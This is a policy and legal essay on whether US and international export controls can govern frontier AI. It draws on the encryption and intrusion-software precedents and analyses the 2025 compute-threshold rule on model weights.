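# Can existing disciplines and export controls govern advanced AI?

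## What there is to govern, and how export controls work

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write computer code, answer questions across the sciences and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They are also dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that helps a software company find flaws in its own product can also help an intelligence service break into someone else's. The United States government has relied on export controls, an older body of law that restricts which goods, software and know-how may go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, began in October 2022 with advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence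 Diffusion* (2025). People disagree about whether such tools are adequate, and about whether the established disciplines (computer science, economics, law, security studies) can supply the knowledge these tools require or a new field is needed.

Some of the questions are technical, such as what a model can do, including after someone bypasses its safeguards. By June 2026, according to press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), researchers had bypassed the safeguards on models from the AI company Anthropic and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Other questions are economic. BIS expected advanced models to raise productivity in the pharmaceutical industry and give students personal tutors, but thought the world would get the full benefit only if companies outside the United States could obtain the models or the chips.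 The economic harm from a restriction depends on how large those gains are and how soon they come.

There are also institutional questions about who decides and who is accountable for harm. The Commerce Department responded to the Anthropic reports with a letter requiring the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. A customer has sued, arguing that the department lacks that power. Strategic questions concern what rivals will do. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and how demand for the chips rose in neighbouring countries.

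Governing advanced AI requires knowing what a system can do, deciding who may build or use it, enforcing that decision, and correcting mistakes. Export controls are mostly a way of deciding and enforcing. They depend on officials already knowing which items are dangerous, and they include no particular method for finding out.

### How a frontier model is made and reached

A model begins as an architecture, a design for a series of mathematical operations, which its developers write as computer code. Before training, its outputs are nearly meaningless. During training, the developers feed it large amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Training the largest models takes big clusters of advanced chips, and leading developers have increased the computing power they use by many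 orders of magnitude in a decade. The finished weights are digital files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. BIS identified the weights as the valuable part because basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or can be reverse-engineered more easily than new weights can be trained.

Most users never hold the weights. They use an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another over a network. The model runs in a data centre and the user receives only its output. People use closed-weight models this way, through either the developer or a licensed host, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A government that wants to influence who has a frontier model can therefore try to control the chips, the weights or access to the model, and export law treats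 each quite differently.

### One decision, step by step

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of dual-use items. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (January 2026 text) divides the exporter's task into 29 steps. These steps are based on five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A polygraph, the lie detector police use, is a convenient example, and BIS uses it to teach newcomers in *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*.

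The exporter first determines whether she has a commodity (a physical good), software or technology, the three categories the regulations cover. "Technology" here means only information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as design drawings, manuals or technical advice. The blueprints for the polygraph therefore count as technology, while the polygraph itself is a commodity.

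She then checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. If another federal agency has exclusive jurisdiction over it, she follows that agency's rules instead. Published software and technology also fall outside the EAR. An item already abroad is subject to the EAR if it is of US origin, if it is foreign-made but contains more than a set minimum of controlled US content, or if it is, under certain conditions, the "direct product" of US technology or software. Under this last test, a chip that a foreign factory made with American tools can be subject to US law. The polygraph is in an American warehouse, so it is subject to the EAR regardless of these tests.

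The next step is classification. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The polygraph's is 3A981, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. In the same position, D stands for software and E for technology. The exporter may classify the item herself or ask BIS, which must answer. If she classifies it wrongly, she still needs any licence required under the correct number. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a catch-all category called EAR99.

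She must also identify the event that the law regulates. If the manufacturer ships the polygraph to a police force in Iceland, that is an export. If the Icelandic police later sell it to Honduras, that is a reexport. If they pass it to a private security firm in Reykjavik, that is an in-country transfer. And if the manufacturer shows unpublished blueprints to a Honduran engineer at its plant in Ohio, that is a deemed export, even though nothing has left the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. It explicitly excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which most people receive software. So a foreign employee may be allowed to run a program but need a licence to see its source code.

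Now the destination matters. Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, which the exporter looks up on a Country Chart with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means that she needs a licence. BIS controls polygraphs for reasons of crime control, and in its worked example there is an X for Honduras and none for Iceland. (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have embargo rules of their own and do not appear in this exercise.)

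Before making the Icelandic sale, the exporter still has to check that no party to the deal is under an order denying it export privileges, and that the EAR restrict neither the user nor the intended use. These checks apply to EAR99 items too. For the Honduran sale, she looks for a License Exception, a standing permission with conditions, for instance for certain temporary exports or for exports to governments. If she meets the conditions of one, she may ship. Otherwise she applies for a licence or gives up the sale. In either case, she keeps records for five years.

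Only a small share of US exports need a BIS licence. The system works because controlled goods, such as polygraphs, are easy to recognise and are shipped to a stated address.

### What publication does

BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the EAR once they are available to the public with no restrictions on sharing them further. Material in public libraries or in subscriptions open to anyone can qualify. Some encryption software and certain software and technology for making firearms remain subject to the EAR even when public. The encryption exception dates from disputes over source code that reached the courts in the 1990s. The exclusion doesn't cover commodities, so a company that has published everything about a chip may still need a licence to export it.

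The test is how information circulates, not how dangerous it is. This makes some sense, because once a file is public, a licence can no longer keep it from anyone. But the result can look perverse. A firm may need a licence to send a controlled technical file to one carefully vetted customer abroad, yet it generally does not need one to post the same file for the whole world.

### Controls on use, letters and the holding category

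A control list covers only what its drafters thought of. End-use controls fill some of the gap by requiring a licence because of what somebody will do with an item, whatever the item is. They depend heavily on what the exporter knows. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so wilful ignorance is no defence, and BIS warns companies against "self-blinding", for example by telling the sales force not to discuss a product's use with customers. But if there are no suspicious signs, the exporter has no general duty to check what a customer tells her. BIS's examples of suspicious signs involve machinery: a buyer who declines the installation included in the price, or an order for 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts.

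A separate prohibition applies to people rather than goods. Americans may not knowingly support certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence users, even by providing a service or when every item involved is foreign. The prohibition still applies when the information involved has been published.

BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for specified exports. One legal basis, which Mayer Brown discusses on Mondaq, is a provision that lets BIS act when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. A letter is quick because BIS does not have to draft a rule, define a technical threshold or reveal its concerns to every competitor and adversary. But a rival firm with a similar product has no published text to tell it whether it will receive a letter too. Congress asked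 for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and letters are timely but not very transparent or predictable.

BIS can use the 0Y521 series to control a new technology temporarily by public rule (as 0D521 if it is software, 0E521 if it is technology) while officials decide whether to give it a lasting ECCN or return it to EAR99. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the series for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that cause concern, so that all developers would know what is controlled. This seems clearly better than sending private letters, but a model's capacity for harm is much harder to specify than a voltage or a clock speed.

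### Remote use

The steps above begin only if something counts as an export, a reexport or a transfer. BIS issued three advisory opinions on how this requirement applies to users who access software or computers over a network. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS answers a company's question about how the EAR apply.

BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing capacity for customers to run their own programs. It held that the service is not subject to the EAR, since the provider isn't shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals explaining how to use the system, that part is an ordinary export. If the customer exports the results of the computation, the provider is not the exporter. The provider also doesn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

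BIS kept one restriction. A US provider would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. This restriction may not catch much, because it depends on what the provider knows, and the company had told BIS that providers do not see what their customers run.

The opinion of January 2011, which BIS lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", concerns the foreign staff who maintain a provider's systems, though it is often cited alongside the first opinion as if it made the same point. BIS reasoned that a provider who isn't the exporter of its customers' data makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator comes across that data at work. In *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), the law firm Nixon Peabody found the first two opinions helpful but narrow, and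 observed that they left the burden of compliance with the user.

The third opinion comes closest to today's AI services. A company had asked about an online store in which customers use an application on the store's server and never download it. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back. This applied even to foreign government users of encryption software that might have required a licence if they had downloaded it. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when. DeButts (2014), in a legal commentary, thought that the opinion completed the explanation of how providers could serve foreign customers without triggering licence requirements.

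The description also fits an API fairly well if "application" is replaced with "model". On this reading, a developer that would need a licence to send controlled model weights to a customer abroad needs none to let the same customer use the model all day. The industry built its business on that understanding, but this does not give it a right to rely on it. An advisory opinion answers one company on the facts it has presented, and BIS stated in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. In November 2026, BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

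### The statute, and the rules abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority for the EAR. As Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*, the State Department controls exports of weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department, under the 2018 Act, controls commercial items that could serve military ends. The Act supports both the list and the catch-all controls on users and uses. It also gave Commerce a mandate over "emerging and foundational technologies", which covers AI. When using that mandate, the department must consider how far the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would effectively limit its spread to other countries. Cremean applies these tests to AI and concludes that controls on hardware have limited benefits and that many controls on software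 would be ineffective.

The main international forum for dual-use lists is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has some forty participating states, including Russia but not China. It is not a treaty. Members agree on common lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition, and each applies the lists through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The process is also slow compared with the pace of frontier AI. BIS (2018) published its rule implementing the December 2017 changes in October 2018, ten months after all the members had agreed to them.

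The European Union's counterpart to the EAR is Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Its common list combines the entries from Wassenaar and the other international regimes, while national authorities issue the licences. Unlisted items may need a licence because of their end use, with a special provision for cyber-surveillance tools. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the Union also counts as an export.

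### What such controls take for granted

These export control regimes all developed around identifiable items such as the polygraph, which has the same capabilities wherever it is shipped. With AI, governments worry about what a model can do, and that can change while its weights stay the same, because someone has found a new way past the safeguards or connected the model to better tools. A file of weights is probably the closest thing AI has to an identifiable item, but it is an imperfect proxy for the model's capabilities.

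The second assumption is that an export crosses a border, and lawmakers have stretched it before. The deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when both people are in the same room, because people can carry knowledge abroad. Remote use is harder to cover, since a foreign customer can benefit from software that never leaves the country, and export controls don't apply unless officials redefine what counts as crossing a border.

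Controls on users also require a known recipient. The paperwork for a polygraph names the consignee, and an order for the wrong voltage for the stated destination may raise suspicion. A company that runs its own model can inspect every request that passes through its servers, which the provider of 2009 could not do. But an account name and a payment card are weak evidence of who is asking, and a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

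Finally, export controls assume that a buyer who is refused a licence can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. The 2018 Act therefore makes foreign development and effectiveness part of its test. The three possible targets differ most on this assumption. BIS justified controlling chips and weights together on the grounds that training frontier models takes enormous clusters of advanced chips, which few can supply or afford. That is reasonable while those conditions last, but it fails for any model whose weights are already public, because anyone with a copy can supply it to others.

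## Encryption and intrusion software: earlier controls on code

The United States tried to control software exports long before AI models became a concern. In the 1990s it restricted encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 2013 it worked with other governments on controls for intrusion software, which attackers use to break into computers. Officials had to scale back the controls in both cases, for somewhat different reasons.

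### Encryption as a munition

For years the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so programmers who wanted to send it abroad came under the same rules as arms exporters. The main reason was to protect intelligence gathering. In a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a senior State Department official warned that if cryptographic products spread, foreign targets could more easily keep vital information from the US government. The official also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers.

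In 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached users overseas through the internet. Zimmermann came under criminal investigation, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but the government could not recover the copies already overseas.

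In November 1996 President Clinton moved all encryption items, except those designed for military use, to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), still generally required a licence for every destination except Canada, but gave weaker products easier treatment. The bureau measured strength by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

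Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review that released it from the special encryption controls. For two years companies could also export 56-bit products, but only if they committed to key recovery, which meant building or marketing products that let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau checked every six months whether each company was keeping to its plan.

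Under the foreign availability provisions of the export statute then in force, an exporter could argue that a control was pointless because buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. President Clinton exempted encryption controls from these provisions. He determined that encryption exports might do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information.

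The bureau also continued to control encryption source code after publication if it was in electronic form. The same code could be exported freely in a printed book. Officials saw the gap and reserved the right to restrict printed code that a computer could easily scan. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program from them.

### Source code in court

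Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The munitions rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is infeasible to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, since anyone could build an encryption system around a publicly available hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

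The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to "export" the code, as well as a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued. The trial court ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one.

The Ninth Circuit majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, but the President had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in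 court. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority rejected this, partly because programmers also write source code for other people to read, and partly because, under that argument, almost any expression might lose protection once computers could act on it, including spoken commands.

The majority emphasised that its holding was narrow. It did not treat all software as expressive, and it offered no opinion on machine-readable object code. A prior restraint can be lawful in the rare case where publication would directly and immediately imperil national security, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

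Judge Nelson, in dissent, accepted that academics such as Bernstein communicate through code, but thought that most people who want encryption code simply want to encrypt their messages. In his view, Bernstein could challenge the rules as they applied to him but could not have them struck down for everyone.

The decision lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened the regulations before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the trial court. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that at a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. He said the government did not want an email from collaborating researchers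 each time they changed an algorithm.

The judge relied on these promises and ended the case in 2003 without ruling on whether the new regulations were constitutional. Accounts differ on the date and the reason. McCullagh (2003) reported a dismissal in October, while Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, dates the ruling to July and gives lack of standing as the reason. Bernstein's own timeline on cr.yp.to gives ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to judge. Whichever account is right, the 1999 opinion is not settled law, because the court withdrew it.

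Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. The trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expressive side.

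In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the controls. The court said that what code does matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would directly reduce them. The evidence did not settle this, and the regulations had just changed, so the court returned the case to the trial court.

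### The liberalisation of 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) overtook both lawsuits. The White House had announced the policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a one-time technical review. They could go ahead if they heard nothing for 30 days after filing a complete request. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but needed a licence for anything more specialised. Restrictions on seven states that the US listed as supporting terrorism did not change.

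Developers could post open-source encryption code online without review, as long as they sent the Bureau of Export Administration a copy or the web address. The bureau accepted that anyone might then download the code, and did not treat posting it as knowledge of a prohibited export. Later in 2000, the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption items* removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

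Companies still have to submit certain encryption products to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for classification and report on others. In 2021, BIS stopped requiring notification for most published encryption source code, but it still requires it for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, since they could download PGP. Defenders can argue more convincingly that the controls affected other users. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for several years the licensing rules gave American companies a reason to ship weaker versions abroad. This probably slowed the adoption of strong encryption and gave intelligence agencies more to read. The length of the delay is hard to estimate, because adoption also depended on how fast people took up email and online shopping.

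Researchers bore some of the burden of the controls. Bernstein spent three years arguing with officials before he sued, and the Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that people in cryptography were censoring themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. Weaker encryption also made foreign customers easier targets for criminals as well as for American intelligence. By 1999 the government wanted electronic commerce to grow, and exporters worried that the European Union would let its own companies sell encryption freely. It's difficult to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the change beyond these commercial pressures.

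### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their dual-use list. Human rights groups had found Western spyware on the devices of dissidents and journalists, and governments wanted some control over who could buy it. The definition covers software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. It excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to examine how software works.

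The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, along with the technology needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not become an illegal exporter. This distinction was sensible, but the controls still covered much of the work of security professionals, who have to build and study attacks in order to stop them.

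*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the proposed US version from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), showed the extent of the problem. BIS would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It confirmed that the entries covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything with rootkit capabilities (hiding deep inside a system) or zero-day exploit capabilities (attacking a flaw unknown to the software's maker). It could also demand the relevant source code. BIS expected to issue broad licences to soften the effect, and asked companies whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research and network defence.

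Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and works out how an attacker could take control of it. Under the proposal, she might have needed a licence to send the manufacturer her unpublished analysis and, because of the deemed-export rule, another to discuss it with an Indian colleague at the next desk. A bank under attack might have needed a licence to send the technical details to its London office. Yet the exclusion for published information would have let the researcher post everything online, where attackers would have learned of the flaw at the same time as the manufacturer.

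BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many argued that the entries described the intended items inaccurately and covered far too much, that licensing would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States returned to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text rather than revise its own draft.

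In December 2017, the members agreed to limit the software and hardware entries to "command and control" tools, a phrase meant to pick out products that an operator could use maliciously. They excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or to respond to a cyber incident, which would free the Texan researcher and the bank from the controls. They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

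BIS published its final version of the controls as an interim rule in October 2021, with a new exception for "Authorized Cybersecurity Exports" (ACE). The rule did not take effect until March 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022), more than eight years after the first Wassenaar agreement.

ACE permits exports to most countries without a licence. It does not cover embargoed destinations or government customers in a longer list of countries. With some exceptions, it also excludes private customers in countries that raise national security concerns or are under arms embargoes, though they can still receive items for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

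The Federal Register notice predicted that the rule would have minimal impact because it was so limited. But DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) judged that the rule's exception depended so much on the facts of each deal that it would help with only a narrow range of exports.

*Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) reports that the department aimed to stop American companies "fueling authoritarian practices". European governments, which adopted the Wassenaar entry earlier, acted against some spyware vendors. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export authorisation of Hacking Team, a Milan company, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich company, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Licensing can therefore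 hinder a particular vendor, but its customers may still have obtained spyware, because they could also buy from companies in countries outside Wassenaar, such as Israel.

### How far the precedents apply to AI models

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and licensing cannot recall them once they have spread. This is the best reason to think controls on AI models will fail as the encryption controls did. It applies fully to open-weight models and to stolen closed-weight models.

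I think the comparison is much weaker for models whose developers keep the weights private. One student could write Snuffle, and competent programmers abroad could write their own encryption from published mathematics. Producing a frontier model requires a large cluster of scarce chips, and its developer can sell access without handing over the weights, whereas people ran PGP on their own computers. Controls on a few companies with secret weights could therefore last longer, particularly if governments also restrict the chips. They would still fail if foreign developers caught up, even if officials declared foreign availability irrelevant, as Clinton did.

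Encryption was also easier to measure. Key length was a good guide to how hard a well-designed product was to break, and anyone could check it. Even so, officials raised the key length they accepted for mass-market products from 40 bits in 1996 to 64 bits in 2000, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) widened mass-market treatment again. No comparable number measures how much a model would help an attacker. A threshold for AI would have to rely on a rougher proxy and would probably need revision at least as often.

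The court cases protect developers less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. People can study weights but cannot read them in that way, so weights look more like object code, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected. A research paper or the training code would have a stronger claim to protection. If a court treated publishing weights as speech, a licence requirement with vague criteria and no deadline would face the same objections as the rules in Bernstein's case, and under *Junger* the government would need evidence of real harm.

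The controls on intrusion software are probably the closer precedent for models that can find and exploit software flaws. Wassenaar's negotiators could narrow their entry by describing tools for commanding an attack, because those tools had a recognisable design. A general-purpose model is hard to fit under an entry for "specially designed" products, because its developer also trained it for thousands of other tasks. If officials base an entry on the ability to find flaws, it will also cover the models that hospitals and banks use to repair their own software.

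The alternative is to follow ACE and regulate by user and purpose. Unlike the exporter of a hacking tool, a company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer who misuses it. But it would still have trouble telling defenders from attackers, and if it refuses customers it is unsure about, some defenders lose a useful tool, which was the main complaint in 2015. The drafters had years to fix their mistake while the technology they described stayed recognisably the same. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a definition that takes eight years to get right would be little use.

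## The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, BIS introduced the first US export control on model weights, a new entry on the Commerce Control List called ECCN 4E091. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which dealt with chips. It measured a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, much as officials who controlled encryption could count the bits in a key.

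The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Because this left no licensing decisions to examine, 4E091 can be judged only by its text and the arithmetic behind it.

### What the entry covered

The entry applied to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. BIS counted the operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, but not those used to collect and select the data.

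BIS excluded open-weight models. It knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. People could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control if they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations (or a quarter of a benchmark figure explained below, if that was higher).

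Closed models weaker than the best open model were exempt too. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one. It exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model that matches the best open one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If that figure was 2 × 10^26, closed models below it would have needed no licence, and people could have added up to 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model without one. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, but it could never fall below 10^26 operations.

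This exemption would have been awkward to apply because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability depends on who is doing the training. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more out of the same computing power. A skilled developer could have stayed below the figure with a model much better than any open one, while a rival who used 3 × 10^26 operations inefficiently to train a poor model would still have needed a licence. Developers could classify their own models, with an optional technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them.

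### Who needed a licence

BIS required a licence to export the controlled weights to any destination, including close allies. It argued that weights can leak from anywhere, and that a terrorist group with a single stolen copy might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for most countries.

It softened this with a License Exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places: twelve European countries, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. These companies could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. They had to store the weights in a facility that met specified parts of BIS's security guidelines for data centres. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with those parts, eight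 months longer than for the rest of the rule.

Where a company was headquartered mattered more than where it would store the weights. An American developer could have put its weights on its own secure servers in Singapore, but a Singaporean bank could not have used the exception to receive them, even at its London office. The bank could still have used the model through an API, because BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting customers abroad benefit from the model.

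The weights counted as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee in California would normally have been a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in the listed countries. Without this exemption, American laboratories would have needed licences for many of their own researchers.

If the American subsidiary of an Emirati company rented a cloud provider's chips in Texas to train a model, the provider would deliver the weights inside the United States, so it would not be exporting them. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent. BIS told providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign and to ask whether it meant to export the model. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

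### Models trained abroad

Controls on American weights alone would have left foreign developers free to train similar models on American chips. BIS therefore extended the "direct product" test, which already covered foreign-made chips, to model weights. It treated a data centre as a kind of factory. If the data centre's chips or servers were among the advanced types subject to the EAR, any 4E091 model produced there was also subject to the EAR, wherever the developer was based. The model remained so even after further training on other hardware.

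Suppose a company in Paris trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips. It could have sent the weights to a German customer under the exception, provided that the customer stored them securely. Because Poland was not on the list, the company would have needed a US licence to send them to a Polish customer, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. BIS reasonably thought that a foreign model trained on American technology posed the same risk as an American one, but its rule meant that a sale between companies in two EU member states could require a US licence.

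### Working out the number

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a common approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

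Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 450 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.08 × 10^26, and the developer would have needed a licence to export the weights. Nobody would expect the second model to be noticeably more dangerous than the first. A developer could also have stayed under the threshold by stopping training slightly early.

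"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 40 trillion tokens. It would have fallen far below the threshold despite its size.

Few organisations could reach 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10^26.

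### The case for counting compute

BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so a company would have known early whether its model was likely to need a licence. Officials could have checked the company's claim about its compute against the chips it owned and how long it had used them. By contrast, tests of what a model can do can only be run once the model exists, and their results depend on how much effort the testers make.

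The threshold also left most of the industry unaffected. University laboratories and start-ups could not train models close to it, and BIS expected the entire Diffusion Rule, including its chip controls, to produce only about 800 additional submissions. A lower threshold would have been hard to defend. BIS thought that controls on weaker models would achieve nothing, because companies already stored these models all over the world and foreign developers offered their own.

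These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. BIS went further by using the count to trigger a presumption of denial for customers outside the listed countries, whether or not anyone had found that the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The count therefore had to be a fairly good guide to danger. But BIS itself said that performance rises with compute "given a fixed model architecture", and developers keep changing their architectures and training methods.

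### The same capability for less compute

Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year, though the halving time could have been anywhere from five to fourteen months.

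Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by Ho and a different group of colleagues, places models evaluated on different tests on a single scale. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are above the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In the same month Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, estimated a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. He looked at the most efficient models released between 2023 and 2025 and included improvements made after initial training. He warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

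Even the lower rates are a serious problem for a fixed threshold. At 3x a year, a capability that required 10^26 operations when BIS issued the rule would require 3.3 × 10^25 one year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. At 6x, the figures are 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24. The developer of an equally capable model would then no longer need a licence.

The rule's chip controls show how much this could matter. They let a buyer in most countries import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* repeats an estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, so the allowance is nearly 1,700 H100s. After two years of progress at 3x a year, those chips could train a model equal to the original 10^26 model in about six months, or about seven weeks at 6x a year. This assumes that the buyer knows the improved methods,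 which leading companies try to keep secret, so the true delay would probably be longer.

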